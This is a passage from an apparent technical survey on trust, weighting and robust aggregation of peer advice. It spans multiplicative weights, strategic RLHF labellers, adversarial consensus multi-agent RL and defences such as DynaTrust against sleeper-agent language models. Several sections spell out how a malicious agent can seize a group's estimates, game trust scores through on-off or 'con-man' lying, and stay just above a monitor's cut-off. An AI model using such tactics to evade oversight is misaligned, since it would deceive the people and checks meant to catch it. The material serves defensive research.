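Instead of estimating accuracies, a learner can adjust the weights directly after each mistake. Littlestone and Warmuth's method, published in 1994, works like this for yes-or-no verdicts:

1. Every peer starts with a weight of 1.
2. The peers give their verdicts. The learner adds up the weight behind each answer and picks an answer at random, with probability equal to its share of the total.
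3. When the right answer becomes known, the learner multiplies the weight of every peer that was wrong by 1 − η. The step size η is a number such as 0.1. If peers give probabilities instead of verdicts, the factor is 1 − η × loss, where the loss measures the error on a scale from 0 to 1.

This gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on independent errors, stable accuracies or honest peers. Let n be the number of peers, m the number of mistakes the best peer makes, and M the number of mistakes the learner should expect to make.

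If peers holding a share F of the weight are wrong in some round, the learner is wrong with probability F, and the total weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηF. That factor is at most e^(−ηF), so after all the rounds the total is at most n × e^(−ηM). The best peer's own weight is (1 − η)^m, which can't be more than the total:

(1 − η)^m ≤ n × e^(−ηM)

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that −ln(1 − η) is at most η + η² when η is at most 0.5, gives

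M ≤ (1 + η)m + ln(n)/η

Suppose the best of five critics makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 rounds. With η = 0.1, the learner should expect at most 110 + 16 = 126 mistakes. With n critics and T rounds, setting η to √(ln n / T) keeps the regret (here, the number of mistakes beyond the best critic's) to at most 2√(T ln n). Going from five critics to 1,000 only about doubles this limit.

The promise is only relative to the best single peer, so if every critic is wrong half the time, the learner may be too. It also doesn't reward combining peers. With η = 0.1, a critic that makes 10 mistakes in 100 rounds has 24 times the weight of one that makes 40. After 1,000 rounds at the same rates, the ratio is more than 50 trillion, while the ratio of their log-odds weights stays at 5.4. Among 101 critics like B, the method would therefore end up following one of them instead of their majority vote, which would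 be far more accurate.

The method does not reverse the advice of anti-aligned peers, because its weights never fall below zero. The learner can get around this by adding an imaginary peer that always says the opposite of E. The guarantee covers only the total number of mistakes, so all of them could fall on the most important items. The learner also has to find out the right answer after each round.

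### Advisers in a marketplace

*Indirect Trust is Simple to Establish* (Parhizkar, Nikravan and Zilles, 2019) handles dishonest advice about service providers with a method closely related to this one, multiplying weights by e^(−η × loss). In its system, ITEA, each adviser predicts the chance that a provider will do a job well. The buyer takes the weighted average of the predictions for each provider, hires the provider with the highest average, and updates the advisers' weights according to how the job went. As in Yu and colleagues' model, the buyer keeps separate adviser weights for each provider.

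Each adviser reports a single probability, so it gains nothing by claiming a million observations. The buyer doesn't have to store past advice, because the current weights already reflect it.

The researchers simulated one buyer, 10 providers and 100 advisers. Dishonest advisers praised or condemned every provider, condemned only the good ones, or answered at random. The researchers compared ITEA with four earlier systems, including TRAVOS and Yu and colleagues' Actor-Critic Trust model, and averaged each result over 100 random sets of providers. ITEA matched or beat all four in the vast majority of settings and needed much less computation or memory than its strongest rivals, TRAVOS and an evolutionary system called MET.

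An earlier study that used one fixed set of providers had reported that MET was better than TRAVOS. Averaged over 100 random sets, the two did equally well, and for any pair of systems the researchers could find sets that favoured either one. This is a reason for caution about other simulated comparisons of trust systems, including several in the earlier sections. In ITEA's own tests, the advisers followed fixed patterns and didn't adapt their lies to the weights.

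### Peers that want influence

A peer that cares about its weight may adapt its answers to the update rule. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the learner cuts weights in proportion to the absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). If the forecaster reports 0.7, its expected error is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If it reports 1, its expected error is only 0.3, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

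With the squared error, the honest report has an expected loss of 0.21 and the exaggerated one 0.3. A loss is called *proper* if honest reporting always minimises its expected value. Suppose peers want to maximise their raw weight, and the learner multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on that peer's report and the outcome. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) shows that honesty is then optimal exactly when the factor comes from a proper scoring rule.

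They also calculated how much selfish peers can hurt a learner whose goal really is a small absolute error, the main measure the poll-aggregation website FiveThirtyEight used to rate pollsters. If the learner always follows the side with more weight, its loss with honest peers is at most about twice that of the best peer. With selfish peers and the usual update, its loss can be four times the best peer's. A proper update lowers the limit to about 3.4 times, and randomising lowers it to 2.62 times. Under mild conditions, though, no algorithm of this type can make the average regret vanish, as it would with honest peers.

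Scoring peers by squared error doesn't fully remove the incentive to misreport, because influence depends on a peer's share of the total weight. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, give an example in which one peer thinks an event has a 50% chance and all the others report 0. If the event happens, the others lose much of their weight, so the first peer's remaining weight becomes a larger share of the total. A low error therefore adds more to that peer's share when the event happens, which gives the peer a reason to report above 50%. With ten peers and a step size of 0.5, the best report is about 0.62. It raises the peer's expected share only slightly, from 12.57% to 12.66%, but it is well above what the peer believes.

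Their solution, the Weighted-Score Update, compares each peer's loss with the average loss, weighted by the peers' current shares:

new share = old share × (1 − η × (own loss − average loss))

Any share that some peers lose goes to others, so the shares still add up to 1 and the learner never has to rescale them. Without rescaling, a peer's new share falls linearly as its own loss rises. The peer therefore maximises its expected share by minimising its expected loss, which under a proper loss means reporting honestly. In the example, the honest report now gives an expected share of 11.13%, and reporting 0.62 gives 11.06%.

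The regret is still at most 2√(T ln n), so the general guarantee is no worse than that of multiplicative weights. In special cases, however, other methods can do better. When the learner averages its peers' forecasts and measures squared error, another standard method has regret that doesn't grow with the number of rounds if the peers are honest.

Freeman and colleagues tested the update on forecasts of 267 American football games per season, and it did almost exactly as well as multiplicative weights. But they replayed forecasts people had already made, so the test shows only that the update combines a given set of forecasts about as well. It can't show whether the update would make people more honest.

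### What the guarantee assumes

The proof requires the learner to see every peer's report and then the outcome. If it can consult only one peer per round, Freeman and colleagues' version of the update has a weaker guarantee, with regret growing as T^(2/3) instead of √T. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) proves a lower bound on this version's regret.

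A learner may also want a panel of several peers instead of one. The simplest extension, described in *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023), treats every possible panel as a single peer and applies the same update. Honesty remains optimal, but the learner must keep a weight for each panel, and there are 15,504 ways to choose five peers from 20.

The most restrictive assumption is that peers care only about their share in the next round. A peer that looks further ahead can sometimes gain by misreporting, although the gains were negligible in the examples from Freeman and colleagues. They proposed another method for such peers but couldn't prove that its regret vanishes.

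Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, solved this problem with a lottery. For each past round, the learner picks one peer at random and gives it a penalty point with probability 1/2 + loss/4. It then follows the peer with the fewest points, and repeats the whole draw before the next round. A peer's report affects the draw only through its own loss, so reporting honestly is its best strategy however far ahead it plans. The proof assumes that each peer regards outcomes and other peers' reports as independent across rounds. This assumption fails if a peer expects its report to influence what others report in later rounds.

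Regret under the lottery grows roughly as √(Tn) instead of √(T ln n). For 100 peers, that makes it about five times as large, ignoring constants and a further logarithmic factor. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that regret must grow about this fast under any exactly truthful method for such peers, but they haven't proved it.

None of these updates would make D honest, because D will give up a little weight to get the approval it wants.

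### Learning from people's preferences

People who help train language models can have the same two motives: to influence the combined feedback and to control the result. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labellers compare a model's answers, and training rewards the model for the kind of answer they prefer.

Hao and Duan assume that labellers want influence. Each labeller reports a probability that people will prefer one answer over another, and the system later observes which one its customers preferred. It then multiplies the labeller's weight by 1 − α × (average squared error), where α is a step size. They prove that honest reporting maximises a labeller's total weight over all rounds. Regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, as described in the first section.

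However, that total adds up raw weights, while the system combines feedback using each labeller's share. Freeman and colleagues' example uses the same kind of update, so a labeller who understood the system could still gain from distorting its reports. Hao and Duan's simulations don't test this, because they generated both the labellers' preferences and the true answers at random. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) extends the model to workers who may care about payment as well as influence, but still requires the method to make honesty in workers' interest over the whole period.

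*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) assumes instead that labellers care about how the trained model behaves. In one of its examples, the first of two possible policies is worth 0.5 to each of two labellers, and the second is worth 0.75 to labeller 1 and nothing to labeller 2. A system that maximises total value chooses the first policy, because its total is 1 and the second's is 0.75. But labeller 1 can pretend to dislike a feature of the first policy that it is indifferent to, which lowers the value it reports for that policy from 0.5 to 0. The reported totals are then 0.5 and 0.75, so the system chooses the second policy, which leaves labeller 1 better off and labeller 2 worse off.

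A method is *strategyproof* if no labeller can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the method in this example isn't strategyproof, and that in the worst case a single strategic labeller can reduce the average benefit from near its maximum to almost nothing. They also prove that, with k labellers, any strategyproof method achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit, even with unlimited data. The proof uses a classic result about voting, which shows that such a method must either always follow one particular labeller's preferences or always choose between the same two options, and either can be terrible for everyone else.

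These are worst cases, and restricting the problem allows a better result. Suppose five people want a setting at 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9. If the system uses the average, which is 4.6, the person who wants 7 can get it by reporting 19. If it uses the median, which is 4, any report above 4 from that person leaves the result unchanged, and any report below 4 moves it further from 7.

Kleine Buening and colleagues' method applies this idea to each feature of the model's behaviour:

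1. It estimates from each labeller's comparisons how much that labeller values each feature, along with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, it takes the median across labellers, for every combination of values within those margins.
3. It chooses the policy whose worst result over all these medians is best.

The most a labeller can gain by misreporting is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeller, so quadrupling the comparisons halves the possible gain. The shortfall from the best policy has two parts, one proportional to √(d/k) and the other to k√(d/n), where k is the number of labellers. Adding labellers reduces the first part but increases the second unless each labeller also makes more comparisons.

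This works only if a labeller's reward is a weighted sum of known features, the comparisons cover the range of possible policies well, and the system can adjust each feature independently. A real language model may not meet the last condition, since making answers shorter may also make them less complete. The first part of the shortfall also shrinks only if the median labeller is close to the average one. If 60 of 100 people value a feature at 0 and the other 40 value it at 1, the median is 0 and the average is 0.4.

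Hao and Duan reach the opposite conclusion, proving that medians don't make labellers honest. In their model, each labeller wants the system to select its own report, so all the labellers converge on the same number, which may be nobody's real opinion. A learner therefore needs some idea of what its peers want before it can choose a safe rule.

Later papers have eased the conflict between honesty and performance. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) treats full strategyproofness as usually too strict and instead limits how much a group can gain by misreporting. In its model, a group cares only about how often the system gives its favourite answer, and does best by naming that favourite truthfully. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out that Kleine Buening and colleagues let labellers manipulate how often they choose each answer, and therefore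 how strong their preferences appear. If labellers instead always give the same answer to a given comparison, they can misstate only which answer they prefer. The paper finds that in this limiting case, ordinary RLHF becomes a strategyproof vote on each issue separately.

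## When agents average each other's value estimates

In consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents send each other their value estimates, instead of the verdicts, preferences and forecasts that make up most of the peer feedback discussed so far. Each agent averages the estimates it receives with its own, so every agent is both a learner and a peer.

This is useful when rewards are private. Each agent sees the situation and everyone's actions, but only its own reward. The team wants to maximise the average of all the rewards, which no member can observe. An algorithm that Zhang, Yang and colleagues published in 2018 lets the agents learn it without sending each other their rewards:

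1. Each agent acts and receives its own reward.
2. It moves two estimates slightly towards what that reward suggests: the team's average reward for this joint action, and the value of the situation.
3. It sends the parameters of both estimates (the numbers that define them) to its neighbours, and replaces its own with a weighted average of theirs and its own.
4. It adjusts its policy, making an action more likely if the estimates show that things went better than expected.

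Without step 3, each agent would learn to serve itself. If all the agents average and the network is well enough connected, they arrive at the same estimate of the team's average.

### A takeover by one agent

Suppose that three agents choose between two plans with these private rewards:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan P | 0 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Plan Q | 8 | 7 | 0 | 5 |

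Each agent starts with its own reward as its estimate and gives all three estimates equal weight. After one round, every agent estimates 4 for P and 5 for Q, and the team correctly chooses Q.

Now suppose agent 3 keeps sending 9 and 0 and ignores whatever it receives. The other two continue to average:

| Round | Their estimate of P | Their estimate of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 3 | 8 and 7 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
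| 2 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 0.1 |

From the second round on, agents 1 and 2 prefer P, which gives them an average of 1.5 instead of 7.5. Agent 3 takes control of the group without misreporting its own reward, as one stubborn speaker can in models of group discussion.

Agent 3 has a weight of only one third in each round, but after ten rounds its numbers make up 98% of the others' estimates. Reducing its weight or adding more honest agents who also average slows this down but doesn't stop it. Even with a weight of 0.01, the gap between the others' estimates and Agent 3's halves about every 69 rounds.

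The honest agents' own rewards pull their estimates back. If they move a tenth of the way towards their own rewards before each round of averaging, their estimate of P settles at 7.75 instead of 9. If agent 3's weight is also reduced to 0.01, the estimate settles at 2.2. Lowering agent 3's weight therefore helps, but only while the honest agents keep learning quickly from their own rewards. The usual convergence proofs require the learning steps to shrink towards zero, and then even a tiny weight lets agent 3 completely determine the honest agents' estimates.

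*Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) proves this for the full algorithm. While policies stay fixed, every agent's estimates converge, with probability 1, to those the adversary would learn from its own reward alone. The policies change more slowly and settle where they locally maximise the adversary's objective, as far as the estimates can represent it. The adversary can also make up its reward, so it can choose the objective the group learns to maximise. The proof assumes a single adversary, learning steps that shrink over time, a network that is connected on average, and estimates that are weighted sums of known features.

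In a simulation with neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover, five agents moved around a grid of 36 squares. Each tried to reach its own target square without bumping into the others. After 200 training episodes, all five reached their targets when everyone averaged their estimates, but only the adversary did when it ignored the others' estimates. The adversary's reward depended only on its own position and collisions, so the others could do little to help it. The test therefore shows honest agents failing to pursue their own goals more than it shows them working for the adversary.

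### Trimming extreme values

Agents can defend against adversaries by discarding extreme values before averaging. In one version, each agent drops the H highest values above its own and the H lowest below its own, where H is the largest number of adversaries it expects.

With H = 1, agent 1 drops agent 3's estimate of 9 for plan P and averages its own estimate of 0 with agent 2's 3. Agent 2 drops both the 9 and the 0 and keeps its 3. After more rounds, both agents end up at 3 for P and, by the same process, at 7 for Q. The averages of the two honest agents' initial estimates are 1.5 and 7.5, so the final estimates are inaccurate, but both agents choose the right plan.

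A cleverer adversary could still defeat the honest agents by sending each a different message. If agent 3 tells agent 1 that P is worth 0 and agent 2 that it is worth 3, agent 1 drops agent 2's estimate as the highest and agent 2 drops agent 1's as the lowest, so the two never learn from each other.

*Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) rules this out by requiring a *(2H + 1)-robust* network, a much stronger condition than a reliable majority. It means that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with 2H + 1 or more neighbours outside it. That member can discard 2H values and still have one left from outside its group. Even if every agent can communicate with every other, the condition needs at least 4H + 1 agents, so tolerating one adversary takes at least five agents.

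Trimming also becomes harder when an estimate has several parameters. In an example from the same paper, three honest agents estimate the average reward in two situations. The first parameter is the estimate for situation 0, and adding the second gives the estimate for situation 1. The correct parameters are 2 and −4, but a faulty agent keeps sending 5 and −10. If the honest agents trim each parameter separately, they drop the 5 along with the lowest honest value, and the −10 along with the highest. Every round therefore pushes the estimates toward the faulty agent's values. The estimate for situation 0 ends up above 3, the largest reward any honest agent receives there.

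Figura and colleagues avoid this by turning each message into a single number before trimming:

1. Each agent updates its parameters from its own reward and sends them to its neighbours.
2. The receiver works out how large a prediction error would explain each neighbour's message. It calculates φ · (vⱼ − vᵢ) / (α|φ|²), where φ is the list of features of the current situation, vⱼ is what neighbour j sent, vᵢ is the receiver's own parameters before its update, and α is the learning step.
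3. It drops the H highest errors above its own and the H lowest below its own.
4. It averages the rest and updates its old parameters as if it had made that average error itself.

Suppose the honest agents in the example already have the correct parameters, the learning step is 0.05, and situation 0 comes up. Their rewards are 1, 2 and 3, so their messages translate into errors of −1, 0 and 1. The faulty agent's message translates into an error of (5 − 2)/0.05 = 60, which the others drop. An adversary can still choose its number, but it can no longer influence each parameter separately.

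If there are at most H adversaries and their behaviour eventually settles, the honest agents' estimates converge to near the honest team's average, and their policies converge to near a local optimum. The size of the error depends on how much the honest agents' rewards differ. If their rewards are the same, the error disappears and the adversaries' messages do no lasting harm, though the adversaries' actions still affect everyone.

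The researchers tested a neural-network version on a similar grid with five agents, comparing trimming at H = 1 against no trimming. In each of three cases, one agent misbehaved: it was greedy and ignored the others, sent constant values, or deliberately worked against the team with full knowledge of the problem. The honest agents did badly in all three cases without trimming, but learned near-optimal policies with it. When all five agents were honest, trimming barely reduced their performance. Each result averages five runs. The comparison doesn't include plain trimming, so we can't tell how much the conversion to a single number contributed.

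Plain trimming is simpler. *An Algorithm for Adversary Aware Decentralized Networked MARL* (Sarkar, 2023) adds it directly to the 2018 algorithm but gives no proof that the agents' estimates will converge.

### The cost of having no memory

Trimming doesn't require checks against known answers or a record of past behaviour, so it works from the first round. But an agent that judges each message only by its distance from the others can't distinguish an adversary from an honest agent with unusual information.

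Suppose that five honest agents can all communicate, and that a plan is worth 2 to four of them and −20 to the fifth. The team's average is −2.4, so the plan is harmful overall. With H = 1, the four drop the −20 and keep their estimate of 2. The fifth agent drops one of their 2s and averages the other three with its own −20, which gives −3.5. If no new rewards arrive, its estimate then rises to 0.6, then to 1.7, and approaches 2. The team approves the plan because the only estimate that reflected the harm has moved close to the others.

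This happens because the fifth agent uses the others' estimates but they don't use its estimates. Averaging preserves the team's total only if each agent has as much influence on the others as they have on it. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) identifies this asymmetry as one of two sources of bias in trimming. The other is an adversary that keeps its values within the accepted range and so pulls the average its way in every round.

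A trust score based on a long record could, in principle, protect the fifth agent and expose a small but persistent lie. But the other agents can't see the fifth agent's reward, so they can't check its report. If they scored it by how often it agreed with them, they would distrust it for the same reason that they trim it, so they need evidence other than agreement.

### Comparing copies of a message

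Agents can compare several copies of the same message. In Lee and Panagou's proposed method, agents send their parameters to their neighbours, who pass them on. A receiver may then get an agent's message directly and through several shared neighbours, and it accepts the message only if enough copies match. If there are three routes and an attacker can corrupt only one transmission at a time, at least two copies will be correct, so the receiver requires two matching copies.

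An unusual estimate passes this test as easily as an ordinary one, so honest dissenters keep their influence. If up to F transmissions can be corrupted, the pairs of agents with at least 2F + 1 routes between them must link the whole team. All other pairs must have so few routes that a forger can't make up the difference. Lee and Panagou prove that the estimates then converge to exactly the values they would have reached without an attack. They also show that a computer can check this condition quickly, whereas no efficient general method is known for checking (2H + 1)-robustness.

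In simulations, ten agents had to form a circle while an attacker altered one or two transmissions at a time. Agents using the new method earned about as much reward as a team that wasn't under attack. Agents using plain trimming or Figura and colleagues' method earned visibly less, although the network met the connectivity requirement for Figura and colleagues' method. Each method had five runs.

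The method assumes that every agent is honest and only the links between them are under attack. It would not protect against agent 3 in the takeover, which sends the same estimate to everyone, because all the copies would match and the others would accept it. Lee and Panagou (2026) make the same assumption in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, an earlier version that uses tables of values. They explain that learning the exact optimum is generally impossible when the agents themselves may be adversaries. Passing on every message also requires a lot of communication, since an agent with 20 neighbours may have to relay 20 estimates to each of them.

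### Trust from outside evidence

Robots can sometimes get evidence about a sender from the physical signal of its message, such as a Wi-Fi transmission. *Learning Trust Over Directed Graphs in Multiagent Systems* (Akgün, Dayı and colleagues, 2022) shows how a group can turn weak evidence of this kind into reliable trust. The paper considers networks where communication may go only one way, so an agent may need to judge a peer that it sends messages to but never hears from.

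Each message comes with a noisy number between 0 and 1 that indicates how trustworthy the sender seems. The number has to average more than 0.5 for legitimate senders and less than 0.5 for malicious ones, and the observations must be independent. The agents then follow two rules:

- For a peer it hears from directly, an agent adds up (observation − 0.5) over all rounds and trusts the peer if the sum is zero or more.
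- For any other peer, it averages the opinions of the direct senders it currently trusts, and trusts the peer if the result is at least 0.5.

In the simulations, observations were spread evenly from 0.35 to 0.75 for legitimate agents and from 0.25 to 0.65 for malicious ones. A single observation therefore has a 37.5% chance of falling on the wrong side of 0.5. After 20 observations, the sum of their differences from 0.5 has the wrong sign only about 3% of the time, and after 50, about 0.1%.

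Akgün and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, every legitimate agent eventually classifies everyone correctly and makes no further mistakes. The result doesn't require a reliable majority, but messages must be able to travel between any two legitimate agents, in both directions, through legitimate agents alone, and at least one legitimate agent must hear each malicious one directly. Malicious agents can spread false opinions early on, but they lose their influence once the agents that hear them directly have gathered enough evidence.

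The researchers tested this with 40 legitimate agents and 60 malicious ones, who knew every agent's true status and always reported the opposite. Over 500 trials, the legitimate agents took an average of 58 rounds to classify every agent correctly in a randomly connected network, and 113 rounds in a ring, because information took longer to spread there.

The requirement that at least one legitimate agent hears each malicious agent was essential. In a network of two legitimate and two malicious agents, one malicious agent was hidden from both legitimate agents. Before the legitimate agents learned to distrust the other malicious agent, it vouched for the hidden one. After that, the legitimate agents had only each other's opinions to rely on, so their false belief persisted and they failed to identify the hidden agent in all ten trials.

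Once the agents have identified trustworthy peers, they could average all of those peers' estimates, including unusual ones, and give other peers' estimates no weight. Akgün and colleagues test only the classification, not whether a team then learns a task better. The approach also depends on what the outside evidence can detect. A radio signal may help to reveal a robot with a false identity, but agent 3 in the takeover could be a genuine member of the team that doesn't use its peers' estimates.

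## How one peer can earn trust and abuse it

A trust score describes how a peer behaved in the past, and a peer with something to gain can change its behaviour once the score is high. In economics, *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models the same problem among people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives they don't know. In its models, a person benefits from building a reputation by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and in some situations then benefits from exploiting that reputation.

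### Betrayal after honest service

Suppose a critic gives 50 honest verdicts, the learner checks them all, and the critic then starts to lie. The critic's beta score is 51/52, or about 0.98, before the first lie and 51/(52 + s) after s lies. The score reaches 0.5 after 50 lies, one for each honest verdict, and falls below 0.5 only at the 51st.

With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the critic can lie for much less time before it loses trust. Even a long honest record gives it a score of only 11/12, and each lie removes a tenth of the remaining favourable evidence, so after seven lies the score is 0.48. But a single honest verdict lifts it to 0.53. Suppose the learner keeps checking every verdict but acts only on those from critics that score above 0.5. The critic can then lie whenever its score is above 0.5 and tell the truth otherwise. Its score will alternate between about 0.52 and 0.48, and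 the learner will act only on its lies.

The critic can abuse trust for longer when the right answers arrive late. With a delay of 20 verdicts, it can lie 27 times before its score drops below 0.5, compared with seven times with no delay. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, call this weakness reputation lag. They also point out that a trader about to leave a market no longer needs a good reputation and can cheat freely, which they consider extremely difficult to combat.

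### Buying back trust

Network engineers call alternating good and bad behaviour an *on-off attack*. *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) explains that the attack exploits most trust systems' tolerance of accidental errors.

In *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*, Salehi-Abari and White (2010) calculated how many honest verdicts a patient attacker must give for each lie. Their "con-man" raises its score to some level T, lies once, and then gives just enough honest verdicts to return to T. At that level, favourable and unfavourable evidence are in the ratio T to 1 − T, so each lie takes T/(1 − T) honest verdicts to offset. That is four honest verdicts per lie at a score of 0.8, nine at 0.9 and 19 at 0.95.

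The number of correct verdicts needed to make up for each false one never rises, so the con-man can continue forever, without knowing any of the system's settings. Salehi-Abari and White prove that three other trust models, two of which give recent behaviour more weight, can also be exploited endlessly. The beta score is accurate here, since a con-man with a score of 0.8 is right four times out of five, but the con-man chooses which fifth of its verdicts to falsify.

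Multiplicative weights limit a learner's mistakes however its peers behave, but an attacker can still do some harm within that limit. *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner with two experts. One is honest and right with a fixed probability, while the other knows every answer in advance and wants the learner to fail. If the malicious expert must fix its whole plan at the start, it can do hardly any better than by lying every time. It then soon loses its weight, and the learner's average loss approaches that of the honest expert.

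Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, study a malicious expert that reacts to its own weight. Suppose the honest expert is right 80% of the time, and the learner halves an expert's weight after each mistake. The malicious expert lies when the two weights are equal. Once its share of the total weight has dropped to a third, it tells the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake, which makes the weights equal again. It lies in one round out of five on average, so both experts are right 80% of the time. The learner's average loss is still 0.227, compared with 0.2 for the honest expert alone.

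By the same formula, the loss is 0.204 for a learner that cuts weights by a tenth and 0.265 for one that cuts them by nine tenths. Harsh cuts do more harm because they also apply to the honest expert's mistakes, each of which then gives the malicious expert a large share of the weight. Bayraktar and colleagues prove that the extra loss disappears in the long run if the learner makes its cuts smaller over time. However, smaller cuts also make the learner slower to detect a real change in a peer's accuracy.

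### Heavier penalties for bad verdicts

A common defence against on-off attacks is to make trust fall faster than it rises. *A Prospect Theoretic Approach for Trust Management in IoT Networks* (2018) observes that a scheme that reacts quickly to an attack may restore trust just as quickly, and argues that a peer should recover its score only after a long period of honesty. *Trustworthy mobile edge caching* (2026) makes trust build slowly at first, so that a few good acts can't produce a high score. *An Efficient Recommendation Filtering-based Trust Model for Securing Internet of Things* (2025) increases the penalty with the number of bad acts.

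Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, apply uneven penalties to teams of language models that write code together. They want to stop *sleeper agents*, which work normally until a particular trigger makes them turn malicious. An agent's trust score is α/(α + β), and the system updates it after each instruction it audits:

- If the instruction was safe, α ← α + ω.
- If it was unsafe, β ← β + ω × Ψ.

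Here ω is at least 1 and is larger for critical tasks. Ψ is a penalty factor much greater than 1, though the paper doesn't give its value.

A small model first screens each instruction that one agent sends to another. It lets clearly harmless ones through and refers the rest to a jury of trusted agents with relevant expertise. Each juror's vote counts in proportion to its trust score multiplied by its stated confidence. The system cuts off any agent whose trust score falls below 0.3 and replaces it with a clean copy.

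Li and colleagues tested this with four frameworks for running agent teams and five language models, mixing five ordinary coding tasks with every attack.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Isolation after a single failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

AgentShield, an earlier defence that judges each interaction without considering past ones, blocked 48.7% of attacks. But the trust history accounts for only part of DynaTrust's advantage. DynaTrust still blocked about 80% of attacks with its trust updates switched off, although it wrongly flagged more ordinary tasks.

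In one run of 100 turns with 20 attacks, a sleeper agent's score fell after each early attack and partly recovered during the honest turns. The system didn't remove the agent until turn 69. The attackers in these tests responded to preset triggers and didn't watch their own scores. An agent that watched its score could stay in the team indefinitely. If Ψ were 5, an agent whose audited instructions were unsafe 30% of the time would settle at a score of 0.7/(0.7 + 5 × 0.3) = 0.32, just above the cut-off, though the jury might still block many of its instructions.

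Heavy penalties also punish honest mistakes. The table shows the long-run scores of critics that differ only in accuracy.

| Accuracy | Errors count once | Errors count five times | Errors count ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

When errors count five times, Critic A from the first section, which is honest but wrong 10% of the time, drops to 0.64. Critic D, which is wrong 5% of the time because it lies only where its own interest is at stake, gets 0.79. The penalty widens D's lead because A makes mistakes more often than D lies.

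The penalised score also no longer estimates accuracy. If the learner put A's 0.64 into the log-odds formula, A's weight would be 0.59 instead of 2.20. A learner that uses heavy penalties should therefore set weights from the ordinary score and use the penalised one only to decide which peers may take part in sensitive work.

If each error counts five times, the con-man needs 20 honest verdicts per lie, instead of four, to keep a score of 0.8, but that number is the same for every lie. Salehi-Abari and White recommend an update called AER, which makes each recovery take longer than the last. After every bad act, it increases the penalty for the next one and reduces the credit for good acts. With one of their settings, recovering from the first five lies takes 4, 8, 15, 30 and 66 honest verdicts. The con-man can't keep recovering, but neither can A, which makes a mistake about once every ten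 verdicts and needs 15 right ones to recover from its third.

Removing distrusted peers can leave the learner worse off. *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (2015) simulated devices that report whether a radio band is in use. When attackers lied 40% of the time, a system that filtered them out made more false positives and more false negatives than one that used a simple majority vote. The attackers were still right 60% of the time, like critic B, and the filter left too few devices to vote.

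### Lies where the gain is large

Suppose a critic judges 100 items. A lie would gain it 1 unit on each of 95 items and 100 units on each of the other five. If it lies on five items at random, it gains about 30 units on average. If it lies on the five valuable ones, it gains 500. Either way, it gives 95 right verdicts and five wrong ones, so its beta score is 0.94.

If a score is based on how often a critic lies, the critic needs a certain number of honest verdicts to make up for each lie. That number may be four or 66, but it doesn't depend on how much the critic gains from the lie. The critic can therefore be honest on everything else and wait for an item where it gains more by lying than it gives up by making those honest verdicts. A heavier penalty only means it has to wait for a more valuable item.

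Kerr and Cohen tested this in a simulated market with 250 sellers who were honest on small sales and cheated on large ones, 250 honest sellers, and 250 sellers who cheated at random half the time. The table shows average profits as a share of an honest seller's. The figures for random cheating come from separate runs without the selective cheaters.

| Trust system | Random cheating | Cheating on large sales |
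|---|---|---|
| Beta score | 63% | 126% |
| TRAVOS | 58% | 225% |
| Trust staked by value | 0% | 35% |

Under the first two systems, selective cheating is profitable but random cheating isn't. The attackers used arbitrary, untuned settings. The results come from single runs, though Kerr and Cohen say repeated runs were very consistent.

The system in the last row is Kerr and Cohen's own. Before each sale, the seller must set aside trust units in proportion to the price. An honest seller gets them back with a bonus, and a cheat loses them. A learner can do something similar by adding an item's value to the critic's record instead of 1. The critic that lied on the five valuable items would then have 95 units of favourable evidence and 500 of unfavourable, for a score of 0.16.

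The drawback is that a few large items dominate the record. With these values, 100 verdicts are only as informative as about seven equally weighted ones. An honest critic with a 10% error rate has a 41% chance of misjudging at least one of the five large items, and one such mistake would badly damage its score. The learner also has to know what each item is worth to the peer, which may be very different from its worth to the learner. Even staking doesn't fully prevent abuse, because a seller that trades honestly and has steady business accumulates more trust units than it needs and can use the surplus to cheat.

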